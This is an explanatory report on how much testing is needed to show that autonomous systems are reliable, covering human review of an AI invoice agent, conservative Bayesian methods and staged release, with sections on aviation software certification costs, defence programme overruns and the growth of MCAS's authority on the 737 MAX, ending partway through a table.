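Standards writers seem reluctant to require the full test distance when the driver stops supervising. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, on cars that drive themselves under some conditions and ask a person to take over when necessary. The draft suggests about as much road testing for these cars as for current cars whose driver supervises all the time. Deriving the distance in the usual way would give an infeasible figure. The draft may be relying on other evidence to fill the gap, which still needs filling even if the full distance is infeasible to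 drive.

#### Is the catch rate known?

The smaller test is valid only if the company knows *d*. It is smaller because testers count the agent's own errors and then credit the clerk with stopping most of them. If they instead treat the clerk and the agent as one system and count only the wrong payments that reach the bank, they need 30,000 clean payments whatever the catch rate is.

The formula for the agent also works for the clerk. To show at 95% confidence that she misses fewer than one error in 100, testers need to see her catch about 300 in a row. If the agent makes one error per 100 invoices, she will meet 300 errors in 30,000 invoices, which is the size of the test that the company hoped to avoid. The same is true for any catch rate, so measuring the clerk on naturally occurring errors doesn't reduce the testing needed. The company has to plant errors, as some experiments on human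 review do, or use a catch rate measured elsewhere, which may not apply.

#### Is it stable?

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, expect the catch rate to fall as automation improves. A safety driver who rarely needs to act may pay less attention and may trust the car too much to step in. Suppose the agent's error rate falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, while the clerk's catch rate falls from 99% to 90%. Wrong payments would still reach the bank at a rate of one in 100,000, so the company would have paid for a better agent without reducing its losses.

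Removing the clerk also takes less extra testing now, because the multiplier is 10 instead of 100. The decision to remove her should be based on her catch rate at the time, with the agent she is supervising.

#### Is it independent of the error?

An average catch rate can be high even when the clerk misses every error of one kind. An agent might make 100 errors, of which 90 are obvious misreadings and ten are payments to convincing forgers. The clerk catches all the misreadings and none of the forgeries, so *d* is 0.9. If the developer then fixes the misreadings, the agent's error rate falls by 90%, but the same ten payments still go to thieves and *d* falls to 0. If forgeries also cost more than misreadings, an estimate of the original loss based on *d* would have been too low.

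Software can be made safer by having separate teams write several versions of a program and taking a vote among the outputs, but the versions may fail together. If they fail independently, the chance that two fail on the same input is tiny. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens because some inputs are hard for every team.

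A forged invoice that gets past the agent has a good chance of getting past a clerk who reads it on the same screen. This is so even though the clerk is a person, not another version of the program, and may have information the program lacks, such as how a supplier sounds on the telephone.

Ordinary testing is also unlikely to reveal that versions' failures are correlated. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, engineers could test for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions failed independently.

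### Testing again after a change

Every test discussed so far applies to one version of a system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts testing as support for a reliability claim only if the testers used the same version of the software that the claim covers. This is because a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much harm a bad repair could do. The only way they see to gain confidence in the new version is to run it for a long time without a failure.

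On this strict view, a developer who releases four versions a year needs four full tests a year. The updates also limit what anyone can learn from live use. If the invoice company's supplier replaces the underlying model every three months, each version handles only 2,500 of the year's 10,000 invoices. Even with no errors, 2,500 payments support a claim of only about one error in 830 at 95% confidence, and the company wanted one in 10,000. RAND's fleet of 100 cars would have a similar problem with monthly updates. Each version would cover about 1.8 million miles, just enough to support the claim about crashes but not the claims about injuries or deaths.

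A long record of improvement doesn't show that the current version of a system is reliable. Zhao and colleagues point out that failures can become less frequent overall even if an occasional update makes things worse. Safety today depends on the latest update, and the trend contains no information about that update until the updated system starts to fail.

Engineers who can show that a change, such as a spelling correction, affects only one part of a program have good grounds for keeping most of their earlier evidence. It is harder to say how much they can keep after a larger change, such as retraining a model, and some of the methods below try to quantify this.

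### Counting smaller failures

Testers could reduce these totals by counting something more common than deaths. Reported crashes are about 174 times as frequent, so the failure-free test for them needs only 1.6 million miles. If a car's crash rate reliably predicted its death rate, that distance would be enough for both.

This assumes a stable ratio between minor and serious failures. The ratio for human drivers comes from a century of experience, but a computer may fail differently. It might cause almost no parking dents but still, very rarely, misread an obstacle and hit it at full speed. Checking the ratio directly would require observing enough deaths to measure it, which brings back the original problem.

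Developers often count disengagements, the occasions when a test car hands control to its safety driver or the driver takes it. Zhao and colleagues argue that this count is a poor measure of safety. Nervous drivers intervene when they don't need to, and inattentive drivers miss real dangers that happen to end without harm. A company can also lower its count by discouraging interventions. Disengagements are still useful for finding faults and planning more tests.

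Extreme value analysis is a more careful version of the idea. Engineers record how close the car came to crashing, for example by its smallest distance from other vehicles, and fit a curve to the closest calls. They use the curve to estimate how often the distance would reach zero. Betschinske and colleagues report work by Åsljung and others in which this method gave crash rates consistent with traffic statistics after much less driving than the failure-free test needs. The results depended heavily on which measure of closeness the researchers chose. The method also assumes that crashes are extreme cases of the same process that produces near misses. That seems reasonable when a car follows too closely, but less so when it fails to detect an obstacle.

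### Giving credit for earlier evidence

Before a car goes on the road, engineers have reviewed its design, run simulations and tested the brakes. The failure-free formula leaves out this evidence, but an assessor can include it using Bayesian statistics. The assessor states how likely various failure rates are before the test, then updates those probabilities with the results.

The conclusion may depend on details of the starting beliefs that the assessor never had grounds for. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify much less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed for cars, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the true failure rate is at or below some engineering goal ε. Many detailed sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the least favourable answer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections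 of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) stresses that this worst case is a cautious reading of the little that the assessor can justify, not what the assessor actually believes.

When the test has no failures, the worst case is simple. It puts all the confidence θ exactly at the goal ε, and all the remaining doubt just above the limit *p*, where a clean run does least to rule it out. Solving for the required distance gives

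*n* ≈ ln[*C*(1 − θ) / ((1 − *C*)θ)] / (*p* − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set ε at one hundredth of the human death rate and *p* at the human rate. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car has reached the goal then needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. RAND's figure is 275 million. An assessor who starts at 10% needs 476 million, and one who starts at about 50% needs roughly the same mileage as RAND's. An assessor who is already 95% confident needs no road test, which is logically correct but somewhat worrying.

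The method therefore moves much of the cost from driving to justifying θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest building a simple, separate safety system, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. A developer's good record provides only limited support for θ. Under a rule that Littlewood and Strigini use, an observer who knows only that ten out of ten projects succeeded should expect the next to succeed with probability 11/12, or about 92%. That is a respectable θ if all ten reached the goal, but few developers could prove that they did. Betschinske and colleagues find no standard method for turning expert knowledge into starting beliefs, and recommend using neutral starting beliefs until such a method exists.

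Conservative inference can also require far more testing than classical methods. RAND's classical method needs about 5 billion miles to show that cars are 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths in testing. Zhao and colleagues' method needs 79 billion, even with 90% starting confidence, because the worst-case beliefs are different in this case. No amount of driving can support a claim better than ε, because the assessor gave no reason to believe one.

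The same approach gives a partial answer to the problem of retesting. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and engineers believe that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate how far the new version must drive to support the same claim. It needs no further driving if the engineers are certain, 19 million miles if they are 99% confident, and 170 million if they are 80% confident. The last figure exceeds the 69 million miles that the old version needed because the old version started with a strong case of its own, while the new one has only weaker grounds for believing that it resembles the old one.

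A similar limit applies when the software stays the same and its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through a case with 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting. Adding 1,000 from the old setting raises conservative confidence from 84% to about 90%, and more old evidence adds very little after that. Reusing old evidence can save a company some retesting, but it has to gather evidence that the change was harmless, and a small doubt about that can add millions of miles of testing.

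### Releasing in stages

An aircraft type enters service after perhaps 1,000 test flights, although a successful one may make 100 million or more. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how this can be reasonable. At certification, regulators need confidence only in the first six months of service, when few aircraft will be flying, rather than in the type's whole life. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six months and a larger fleet. Researchers have since adapted this approach to driverless cars, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes it as "confidence bootstrapping". The operator limits each stage of driving to what a conservative estimate of failure-free running can support.

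The invoice company could do the same by letting the agent pay small invoices alone for a few months and then raising the limit. The agent would do useful work while being tested. But this approach assumes that the early cases resemble the later ones, that somebody will notice a failure quickly, and that the company will stop if one occurs. Updating the agent between stages raises the retesting problem again.

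Staging doesn't make the system any safer, though. After 1,000 flights without a failure, the observer with no prior opinion can be 95% confident of no failure in only the next 53 flights. Each success adds a little confidence, but the chance of getting from 1,000 flights to a million without a failure is still one in 1,000, however many stages there are. Regulators can assume much better odds only because they already have strong evidence from the work before release. Without such evidence, staging mainly limits how many people are exposed when the first failure comes, and early users bear a risk that later users avoid.

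## What certified aviation software has cost

When regulators approve an airliner after a thousand test flights, they rely heavily on the work engineers did before the first one. For software, that work mostly consists of meeting the objectives of DO-178C, and most of the cost is engineers' time. Companies rarely publish how many hours they spend, so the public evidence consists of one well-documented project, some rules of thumb and a lot of marketing material.

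### Five lines a day

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, a computer reads the pilot's controls and moves the control surfaces. Between June 2013 and December 2017, a Brazilian company developed fly-by-wire software at Level A, the most demanding grade, because a failure could destroy the aircraft. An American supplier wrote the low-level code that connects this software to the hardware. The company withheld its real name and appears in the published record as Harpia.

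| | Estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 140,000 | 170,000 |
| Effort | 1,257 person-months | 1,780 person-months (270,560 hours) |
| Duration | 30.6 months | 54 months |
| Average team | 41 people | 33 people |
| Largest team | 50 people | 55 people |

Dividing the hours by the lines gives about 1.6 hours per line, or five lines per person in an eight-hour day. The daily output is so low because the hours include time spent planning, specifying, reviewing and testing the code, as well as writing it.

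Of the 71 objectives for Level A, 43 concern verification, and Harpia's staffing reflected this. The team had seven people during planning, 12 while writing requirements, 40 in design, 45 in coding, 50 in integration and 55 in verification. The planners' cost model had assumed a division of effort closer to that of ordinary software, with 52% in coding and 31% in integration and testing.

The true number of hours per line may be higher than 1.6. The estimate covered both companies' software, but it's unclear whether the actual hours include the American supplier's. If the line count includes the supplier's code but the hours leave out its work, the figure is too low. Harpia's engineers also used certified tools to generate code, and a team writing everything by hand would probably have needed longer.

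Even so, the figure is close to one from spaceflight. Cook, on a programming blog, describes an interview in which Hans-Joachim Popp of DLR, the German aerospace centre, said its developers produce about 0.6 lines of code an hour, or 4.8 in an eight-hour day. They also write an average of 12 lines of test code for every line of flight code.

### Why the estimate was too low

Harpia's planners used COCOMO II, a widely used formula for predicting software effort from the amount of code and the circumstances of the project:

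effort in person-months = 2.94 × (thousands of lines)ᴱ × *M*

The exponent *E* depends on five features of the project, such as how well the team works together. For Harpia it was 1.11, so twice as much code would take about 2.16 times the effort. *M* is the product of multipliers for factors such as the programmers' skill and the complexity of the software. For Harpia *M* was 1.767, and the formula gives 1,257 person-months for 140,000 lines of code.

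Two of the multipliers in COCOMO II, developed by the USC Center for Software Engineering (2000), come close to measuring assurance. Very high required reliability adds 26% to effort, and very high documentation adds 23%. Multiplied together, they raise effort by 55%. The reliability scale ends at "risk to human life", so the model doesn't distinguish software that might kill one passenger from software that might kill three hundred. It would therefore apply the same reliability multiplier at Levels A and B, because Level B already includes failures that could kill a few of the people on board. The model describes very high documentation, which aviation regulators require, as "very excessive for life-cycle needs".

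Harpia took 42% more effort than its planners had estimated. The published error is 40%, but the formula printed with it divides the shortfall by the actual effort, which gives 29%. The 42% figure is more useful for setting a budget.

The researchers who published the case suspect that COCOMO II leaves out much of the work that DO-178C requires, such as reviews of requirements, code and test results, some of them by an independent person. That's plausible, but the numbers don't support it very strongly. With the final 170,000 lines in place of the planners' estimate of 140,000, the same formula gives about 1,560 person-months, so the size error accounts for nearly three-fifths of the shortfall. The planners also left out a 14% penalty that the model prescribes for their tight schedule. With both corrections, the formula gives about 1,778 person-months, compared with the 1,780 the project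 took.

The close match is partly luck. The planners chose the multipliers by judgement, and a project that took 54 months didn't really have a tight schedule. Even so, a simpler reading of Harpia is that the software grew by a fifth and every additional line had to go through the whole Level A process, so it would be a mistake to cite the project as proof that ordinary cost models badly underprice certification.

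*The Cost of Quality* (Ganssle, 2012) describes a more hopeful result, also based on COCOMO. In work on IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, Benediktsson estimated that software whose failure could kill one person takes about 1.7 times the effort of ordinary software, and that a company with very mature processes can save enough to cancel the difference. These are outputs of the model rather than measurements. The comparison also sets a well-run company's safety-critical software against a disorganised company's ordinary software. The well-run company would presumably write ordinary software more cheaply too, so safety would still cost it extra.

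### How much each level adds

The most quoted numbers on how cost changes between levels come from a report on certifying future radio equipment, which the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins prepared in about 2009 for Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organisation. *Functional Safety*, the engineering consultancy Solcept's guide to estimating such projects, lists these numbers alongside several others. One engineer produces 25 to 64 lines of code a day at Level D, 15 to 40 at Level C, 8 to 20 at Level B and 3 to 12 at Level A. Output falls by a factor of five to eight from Level D to Level A.

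The consultant Vance Hilderman disagrees, writing in *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* that Level D costs 15% more than ordinary software of medium quality and that Level C takes 35% more effort than Level D. Solcept interprets Hilderman's figures as a 10% increase for the next step, from C to B. Hilderman calls the last step "quite minor". The table shows the factor by which effort rises at each step. It includes a second set of Rockwell Collins figures, which Solcept takes from the same report.

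| Step | Rockwell Collins, from lines per day | Rockwell Collins, second model | Hilderman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software to D | not given | 2.0 to 2.9 | 1.15 |
| D to C | 1.6 to 1.7 | 1.54 | 1.35 |
| C to B | 1.9 to 2.0 | 1.43 | 1.10 |
| B to A | 1.7 to 2.7 | not given | "quite minor" |

Going from ordinary software to Level B therefore multiplies effort by about 1.7 on Hilderman's account and by 4.4 to 6.4 on Rockwell Collins's second model. The largest gap between the two is in the first step, from ordinary software to Level D, before any of the really demanding levels. (Rockwell Collins stated this step relative to an older Hilderman estimate, and Solcept added the percentages together, so the range of 2.0 to 2.9 is partly Solcept's interpretation.)

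#### Baselines

Much of this gap may come from what each side counts as ordinary development. Hilderman's baseline is a company that already plans, reviews and tests its software in a fairly organised way. Solcept's own rule of thumb gives normal development a cost of 1, structured development with written requirements and reviews a 3, Levels D and C a 5, and Levels B and A a 7. A disorganised company moving to Level A would therefore pay seven times as much as before, while a well-organised one would pay a little over twice as much. Much of what people call the cost of certification is the cost of careful, documented work, which some companies do anyway.

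#### The later steps

Hilderman gives reasons for the small cost increases at the highest levels. Level B requires testers to exercise every branch of the code, but the tests of detailed requirements already done at Level C cover 80 to 90% of the branches or more. Level A requires a hundred times the reliability of Level B, but engineers get that mainly from duplicate hardware.

The first reason is convincing. The second explains where the reliability comes from but doesn't show that the software work is small. *Safety and commercial realities in an avionics application* (Kesseler and van de Sluis, 1998) describes what Level A involved for a cockpit display module at NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory. The team had to achieve modified condition/decision coverage, which the US military guide also requires at its highest level. They also planned to run every module and integration test on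 the real hardware twice, once with measuring code inserted and once without, in case the measuring code changed the results.

#### Samples and interests

Neither set of figures comes from a known sample. Rockwell Collins attributed its numbers to "industry averages" and similar metrics, whose source Solcept could not identify. Hilderman's come from dozens of "gap analyses", each lasting two to four weeks, in which a consultant compares a client's current process with the standard. A gap analysis can identify missing activities well, but it is a poor way to estimate how many hours they will take. The percentages are also hard to reconcile, because Hilderman puts the overall increase from DO-178C at 25 to 40%, while the steps up to Level C already add up to 55%.

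Both sources had something to sell. Hilderman's firm offers training and checklists that it says will reduce the cost of certification, so it benefits if customers believe the cost is manageable. Rockwell Collins sold certified equipment and, as a manufacturer advising a public body on future equipment, had some reason to estimate high.

Another problem with the lines-per-day figures is that Level A software is often harder to write than Level D software, whatever the standard requires. A flight-control program has to respond within milliseconds, unlike a page showing the flight plan. COCOMO II adds 34% for very complex software, and correcting for that would reduce the five- to eightfold difference to roughly four- to sixfold, which is still far larger than the difference in Hilderman's figures.

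Harpia's five lines a day fall within Rockwell Collins's range for Level A and below its range for every other level. This supports the Level A figure but isn't evidence of the growth between levels, because nobody knows how fast the same team would have written the same software at Level D. Output also varies widely within a level. A fast Level A project produces four times as many lines a day as a slow one, a bigger difference than between any two adjacent levels.

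A better comparison could be made between parts of a single device like NLR's display module. The module handles about 100 flight parameters, and its software for the aircraft's attitude is at Level A, for radio position at Level B, and for the flight plan at Level D. A team working on such a device could record its hours separately for each part, which would allow a comparison of the three levels with the same people, tools and customer. The parts would still differ in difficulty, but much less than a flight-control program and an unrelated Level D product.

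### Prices in dollars

Prices per line vary even more widely than hours. *Critical Software Cultures* (Prause, 2016) says development processes can add from a few cents to almost $1,000 per line. Aviation Today's *DO-178C* cites a figure of about $100 per line in some cases from Real-Time Innovations, which sells certified software. An All About Industries article by a seller of testing tools says the Boeing 787 has 6.5 million lines of software that cost $4 billion, or about $615 per line. At that price, Harpia's code would have cost $105 million, or nearly $390 for every hour worked. The Boeing total probably includes substantial costs besides programmers' and testers' time.

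Recent figures are scarce. Aubert (2026), in *DO-178C and DO-254*, put the average cost of certifying Level A software at €18 to €25 million, and wrote that costs had roughly doubled since 2015 although the engineering had not changed. Divided by Harpia's hours, that average would be €67 to €92 an hour, a believable rate for engineers, so the amount is plausible. But Aubert was writing on a software vendor's blog and arguing that companies need better tools for managing evidence. Aubert credits the average to a 2025 benchmark by RTCA, the body that publishes DO-178C, but the benchmark's sample and method are unknown. The claim that costs have doubled needs better evidence.

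Some certification costs have little to do with how rigorous the engineering is. Rockwell Collins found that it was spending more on certification than on product development for the first time. Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* attributes this to approval in several countries and to more integrated cockpits. *Integrating air transport elicits the need to harmonise software certification* (Kesseler, 2004) reports that over ten years, Airbus obtained 13 type certificates from the European authorities, 13 from the FAA and 130 from other countries. Each extra approval takes time and money, even when it teaches engineers nothing new about the aircraft.

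Developers can sometimes omit some of the standard's requirements. Kesseler reports that the developers of EGNOS, a European satellite navigation system, fully met 40 of the 66 requirements in the previous edition, DO-178B, and partly met another four. They had decided that air transport's use of the system did not justify the cost of meeting some of the others. However, they had to persuade the certifying authority that each omission was harmless, which also took time and money.

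### What practitioners think the money buys

People who pay for certification have long doubted parts of it. In 1998, a team working for the FAA held two workshops where participants from industry and government raised more than 200 concerns about DO-178B and the approval process. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports that participants questioned whether some required activities were effective and whether the standard offered any benefit beyond other accepted practices. The team warned that participants might not represent the industry, and people with complaints do have more reason to attend.

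They had a point about the evidence, though, because Kesseler found none showing that each of the 66 requirements is necessary or effective. Catastrophic failures are so rare that a clean record can't show whether the requirements work, for the same statistical reason that makes a billion hours of testing impractical. NLR's earlier work on a satellite suggests that a careful team can do very well under other rules. The team followed European space standards and aimed to test all of the code. According to Kesseler and van de Sluis, the 20,000 lines that controlled the satellite's attitude and orbit showed only one error after delivery, both in tests on the assembled satellite and during its operating life. One success on a fairly small program is weak evidence, and errors that never caused trouble would not have been counted.

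*Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (Gleirscher and Nyokabi, 2018) surveyed 124 safety practitioners online in 2017, from aerospace, the car industry, railways and other fields. Asked how people in their field viewed safety, they most often answered that it was a necessity independent of cost. Of the 93 who answered a question about money, 36% thought economic factors often had a strong influence on how their projects handled hazards, 48% thought this happened rarely or occasionally, and 9% saw no such influence.

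These answers call for some caution because the participants were volunteers, and safety engineers may like to think that money doesn't affect their decisions. They may also not be present when managers set the budget. One participant complained that safety becomes more expensive when safety engineers join a project late, which suggests that companies could spend less on the same safety work by involving these engineers earlier.

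If the majority is right, companies usually buy the assurance the standard requires without first comparing its price with the losses it prevents. Harpia's 270,560 hours then show how much work Level A requires, but not whether the last 50,000 hours made the aircraft noticeably safer. Prause argues that expensive processes can lower total cost when failures are expensive enough. That must be true in some cases, but identifying them requires an estimate of the failures avoided, and none of these sources includes one.

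### From severity to autonomy

All of these figures compare levels of rigour, and aviation sets the level by how severe a failure would be. A failure can be severe even when the system has little autonomy. The NLR display module, for example, mainly checks sensor readings and passes them to the pilots' screens. It doesn't fly the aircraft, but a pilot in cloud has to trust the displayed attitude, and a wrong value could cause a crash. The code for that value is therefore at Level A, like Harpia's flight-control software. DLR's space probes have no crew, but their code takes almost the same time per line as Harpia's, probably because a single bug could waste years of work and billions of dollars.

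The figures are relevant to autonomy only when removing a person makes a failure more severe. Suppose a function has 10,000 lines of code and is at Level C because the pilots could cope if it failed. At Rockwell Collins's rates, it would take about 2,000 to 5,300 hours to develop. If the aircraft no longer has pilots and the same failure becomes catastrophic, the function moves to Level A and takes about 6,700 to 26,700 hours, or three to five times as many. On Hilderman's figures, the increase would be little more than 10%. A function already at Level A would cost the same per line as before.

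There would also be more code, because software would have to do whatever the pilots used to do, such as noticing smoke or choosing a field to land in. With Harpia's ratings in COCOMO II, doubling the code slightly more than doubles the predicted effort, even if the level stays the same. For software already at Level A, the extra code could easily account for the larger part of the cost.

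## Defence programmes and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Brazilian fly-by-wire project took 42% more effort than planned, and outsiders know this only because researchers wrote it up. Weapon programmes overrun on a far larger scale, and their overruns are public because auditors report on them to Congress every year. Those overruns may not be the cost of making complicated, increasingly autonomous machines safe.

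An overrun, though, is only the gap between a project's actual and predicted cost, so it does not show how much the project spent on testing. A programme could spend heavily on testing without overrunning if it had budgeted accurately, or overrun despite testing too little because its estimate was too low. A case report is evidence about autonomy only if it separates the cost of assurance from other costs and shows that this cost rose because people had handed over decisions to the system.

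### The F-35

In 2001, the US Department of Defense expected to pay $233 billion for its F-35 fighters. By the end of 2023, the estimate had risen to $485 billion, according to the Government Accountability Office's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). Breaking Defense (2026) puts the latest figure at about $536 billion. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Price Rising due to New Upgrades, Inflation, More* attributes the most recent rise to inflation and the cost of upgrades.

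GAO's cost table separates development from procurement but not software from hardware, so it can give only a rough upper limit on how much software testing contributed to cost growth. Of the $252 billion in growth between 2001 and 2023, $197 billion was for buying aircraft and $53 billion for developing them. Most software work falls under development, so even if all the extra development money had gone to software testing, testing would explain only about a fifth of the growth. The true share must be far lower, since a new stealth fighter also requires a lot of hardware development. The limit is rough because late software can also raise procurement costs by delaying finished aircraft.

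Software matters more in Block 4, a package of upgrades to aircraft already in production. The original plan was to deliver 66 new capabilities by 2026 for $10.6 billion. By 2021 the estimate had reached $16.5 billion, and officials now expect to finish a smaller set in 2031 at the earliest. GAO attributes the extra $5.9 billion to a larger scope, development delays, testing and laboratory upgrades, and the lack of a sound business case, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

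Better figures may be slow to arrive. According to GAO, as of July 2026 the programme had not told Congress how the costs of Block 4 capabilities compared with the original estimates. That same month the Pentagon blocked an F-35 review, which it had not done in over 20 years, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026).

Many Block 4 capabilities depend on TR-3, a $1.9 billion set of new hardware and software that is three years late. The supplier delivered an immature processor late and with defects, a new sensor system fell behind schedule, and the software was unstable. Test pilots found startup unreliable, which GAO attributes to a combination of software and hardware flaws. The cost of such a fault would be hard to assign to either hardware or software, even with complete invoices.

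By May 2025, the department had accepted 174 aircraft that had TR-3 hardware but could not fight. It was withholding about $5 million on each, or up to $870 million in total, until the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, met certain conditions. This is a delayed payment, not an extra cost, but it gives some idea of what the missing capability was worth to the customer. The programme also gave Lockheed Martin more than $100 million for better software laboratories, using money from bonuses the company had failed to earn for on-time delivery. This is one of the few F-35 figures directly linked to software development and testing.

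The delays also affected aircraft in service. Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that Air Force officials blamed the latest fall in readiness partly on late software, along with scarce parts and corrosion.

Very little of this came from giving the aircraft more authority. The F-35 has a pilot, and of GAO's three examples of Block 4 upgrades (new weapons, a better radar and collision-avoidance technology), only the collision-avoidance technology might take a decision away from that pilot. Changing software and hardware that depend on each other was expensive on the F-35 even though the pilot's role stayed almost constant.

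### Aircraft without a pilot

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers several machines with nobody aboard, as well as crewed ones.

| Programme | Crew aboard | Latest trouble | Main reported causes | Software's share of acquisition cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-25, refuels carrier aircraft | No | 2½ years late | Building the first test units, qualifying parts | 1.17% |
| MQ-4C Triton, surveillance aircraft | No | Operational testing 8 months later than last reported | Software deficiencies, approval of the test range | 6.80% |
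| ORCA, large submarine | No | About 5 years late | Sourcing materials, building pressure vessels | Unknown |
| Ship to Shore Connector, landing craft | Yes | Cost up by over $2 billion since the last assessment | Labour, materials, overheads | Not available |
| Columbia class, missile submarine | Yes | First boat at least 18 months late | Construction delays | Not available |

Of the three uncrewed machines, only Triton had software as a leading cause of delay. Software's share of the cost is almost six times as high for Triton as for the MQ-25, so removing the crew doesn't determine that share. Kassab's *Testing Practices of Software in Safety Critical Systems* cites a figure of 30% for the crewed F-22 fighter, but that is a share of development costs only, excluding production.

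These costs are for software rather than for assuring it, and some of them don't appear in the government's accounts. Boeing wrote ORCA's software with its own research money. According to GAO, the Navy had no rights to the data, couldn't see the code, and relied on Boeing to make changes. A buyer in that position can test the submarine from outside but can't review the code, whatever its budget.

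An uncrewed aircraft is not necessarily autonomous. The MQ-25 and Triton both work with ground control stations, so people still make some of the decisions. The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, would be a better test because one pilot is supposed to direct several of them and can't fly each one, but GAO's 2026 volume doesn't assess the programme separately. In its 2025 budget, the Air Force planned to spend about $8.9 billion on the programme over five years, a total that covers far more than testing.

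The Air Force's 2024 budget request included nearly $50 million to start Project VENOM, which fits six F-16s with software that can fly them while a pilot stays aboard, ready to take over. The Air Force was willing to spend that much in a year to find out how such software behaves, but the figure is not an estimate of how much testing would be enough to remove the pilot.

#### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Developers must verify and validate the weapon's hardware and software and test it under realistic conditions, including against an adversary who adapts. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the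 use of force. If the system changes after release, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again.

Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from this review, as are some systems that defend bases or ships under an operator's supervision. The developer of an uncrewed jet that takes off, navigates and manoeuvres alone could therefore avoid the review by leaving the choice of target to a person. Whether a weapon needs the review depends much more on which decisions the owner delegates than on how many.

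The directive doesn't set a test budget or a minimum number of trials. Kapusta and colleagues explain that either would be hard to choose for software that learns from data, because a small change in the input can produce a chaotic change in the output, and testers may need more data than they can feasibly collect.

#### Fewer people to oversee the tests

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in 1983 so that someone independent of the buyers would judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth reduced its staff from 94 to 46, ended its contractor support and promised savings of more than $300 million a year.

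Savings of $300 million from 48 posts would be over $6 million a post, so most of the money must come from contractors and their work. The sum is also small compared with the cost of the programmes the office oversees. In a single year, the estimated cost of the major programmes that GAO had assessed the year before rose by $51.8 billion, over 170 times as much. If the office mostly duplicated other testers' work, as Hegseth argued, the cut is a real saving. If it caught problems that others missed, the cost of missing them will appear years later in the budgets of individual programmes, and nobody will attribute it to the cut.

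### Errors that surface late

A mistake in an aircraft's requirements costs very little to fix before design work begins. Once engineers have designed, coded and tested to the faulty requirement, they have to find and change everything that depends on it, then repeat the tests. If production has already started, they also have to modify finished aircraft.

Kassab gives the usual figures for errors in safety-critical software. About 70% arise in the requirements and the architecture, and 80% of all errors surface only when engineers integrate the parts, or later. Fixing an error that late can cost 300 to 1,000 times as much as fixing it in the phase where it arose.

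Suppose a project has ten errors in its requirements, each of which would take an hour to fix immediately, but the team finds eight of them late. If a late fix takes 300 times as long, fixing all ten takes 2,402 hours. If it takes 10 times as long, fixing them takes 82 hours. The case for spending more on early checks depends heavily on which ratio is right.

The evidence for the high ratios is weak. Kassab repeats them from a 2013 white paper by the Software Engineering Institute, and takes the 70% from three works published between 2002 and 2004. The ratio of 1,000 is an upper limit, not an average. Errors that survive until integration also tend to be difficult ones that would have taken longer to fix at any stage. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2017) examined 171 software projects and found no consistent rise in the effort needed to fix errors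 later, though late fixes in those projects did not require taking an aircraft apart.

The F-35 is a better example of that kind of fix. Its managers deliberately began production before development was finished. GAO counted 830 distinct ways in which aircraft had failed to meet the contract, 475 of them still unresolved in March 2025, and the programme requested over $283 million for work that included correcting some of these defects. Many were parts that cracked, corroded or wore out too soon, so late discovery is expensive for hardware too. The MQ-25 programme is taking a similar risk by planning to acquire three production aircraft before development testing ends.

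Discovering errors late probably does become more expensive with autonomy, whatever the exact ratio. In a NASA study that Kassab cites, missing requirements were the most common requirements error, at 33%. A clerk or a pilot can fill these gaps, so developers need to find more of them before release if the system will replace that person. Current practice seems poorly suited to this. In Kassab's survey, only 59% of the safety-critical projects applied quality checks to the requirements, and 66% reportedly had too little time to test before deployment, compared with 39% of other projects. The safety-critical sample was only 62 responses.

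### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

Boeing gave MCAS, a piece of software on the 737 MAX, much more authority without a matching increase in assurance. The MAX's engines are larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added MCAS to counter this by turning the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS acted without the pilots' approval, and Boeing left it out of their manual.

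Official investigations in Indonesia and the United States traced how the authority of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, grew. In the table, "angle of attack" means the angle at which the wing meets the air.

| Version | When it could act | What triggered it | How far it could move the stabiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | Fast, sharp turns | High angle of attack together with a high g-force | 0.6 degrees |
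| From March 2016 | Also slow flight near a stall | A high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor | 2.5 degrees, and again if the reading stayed high |
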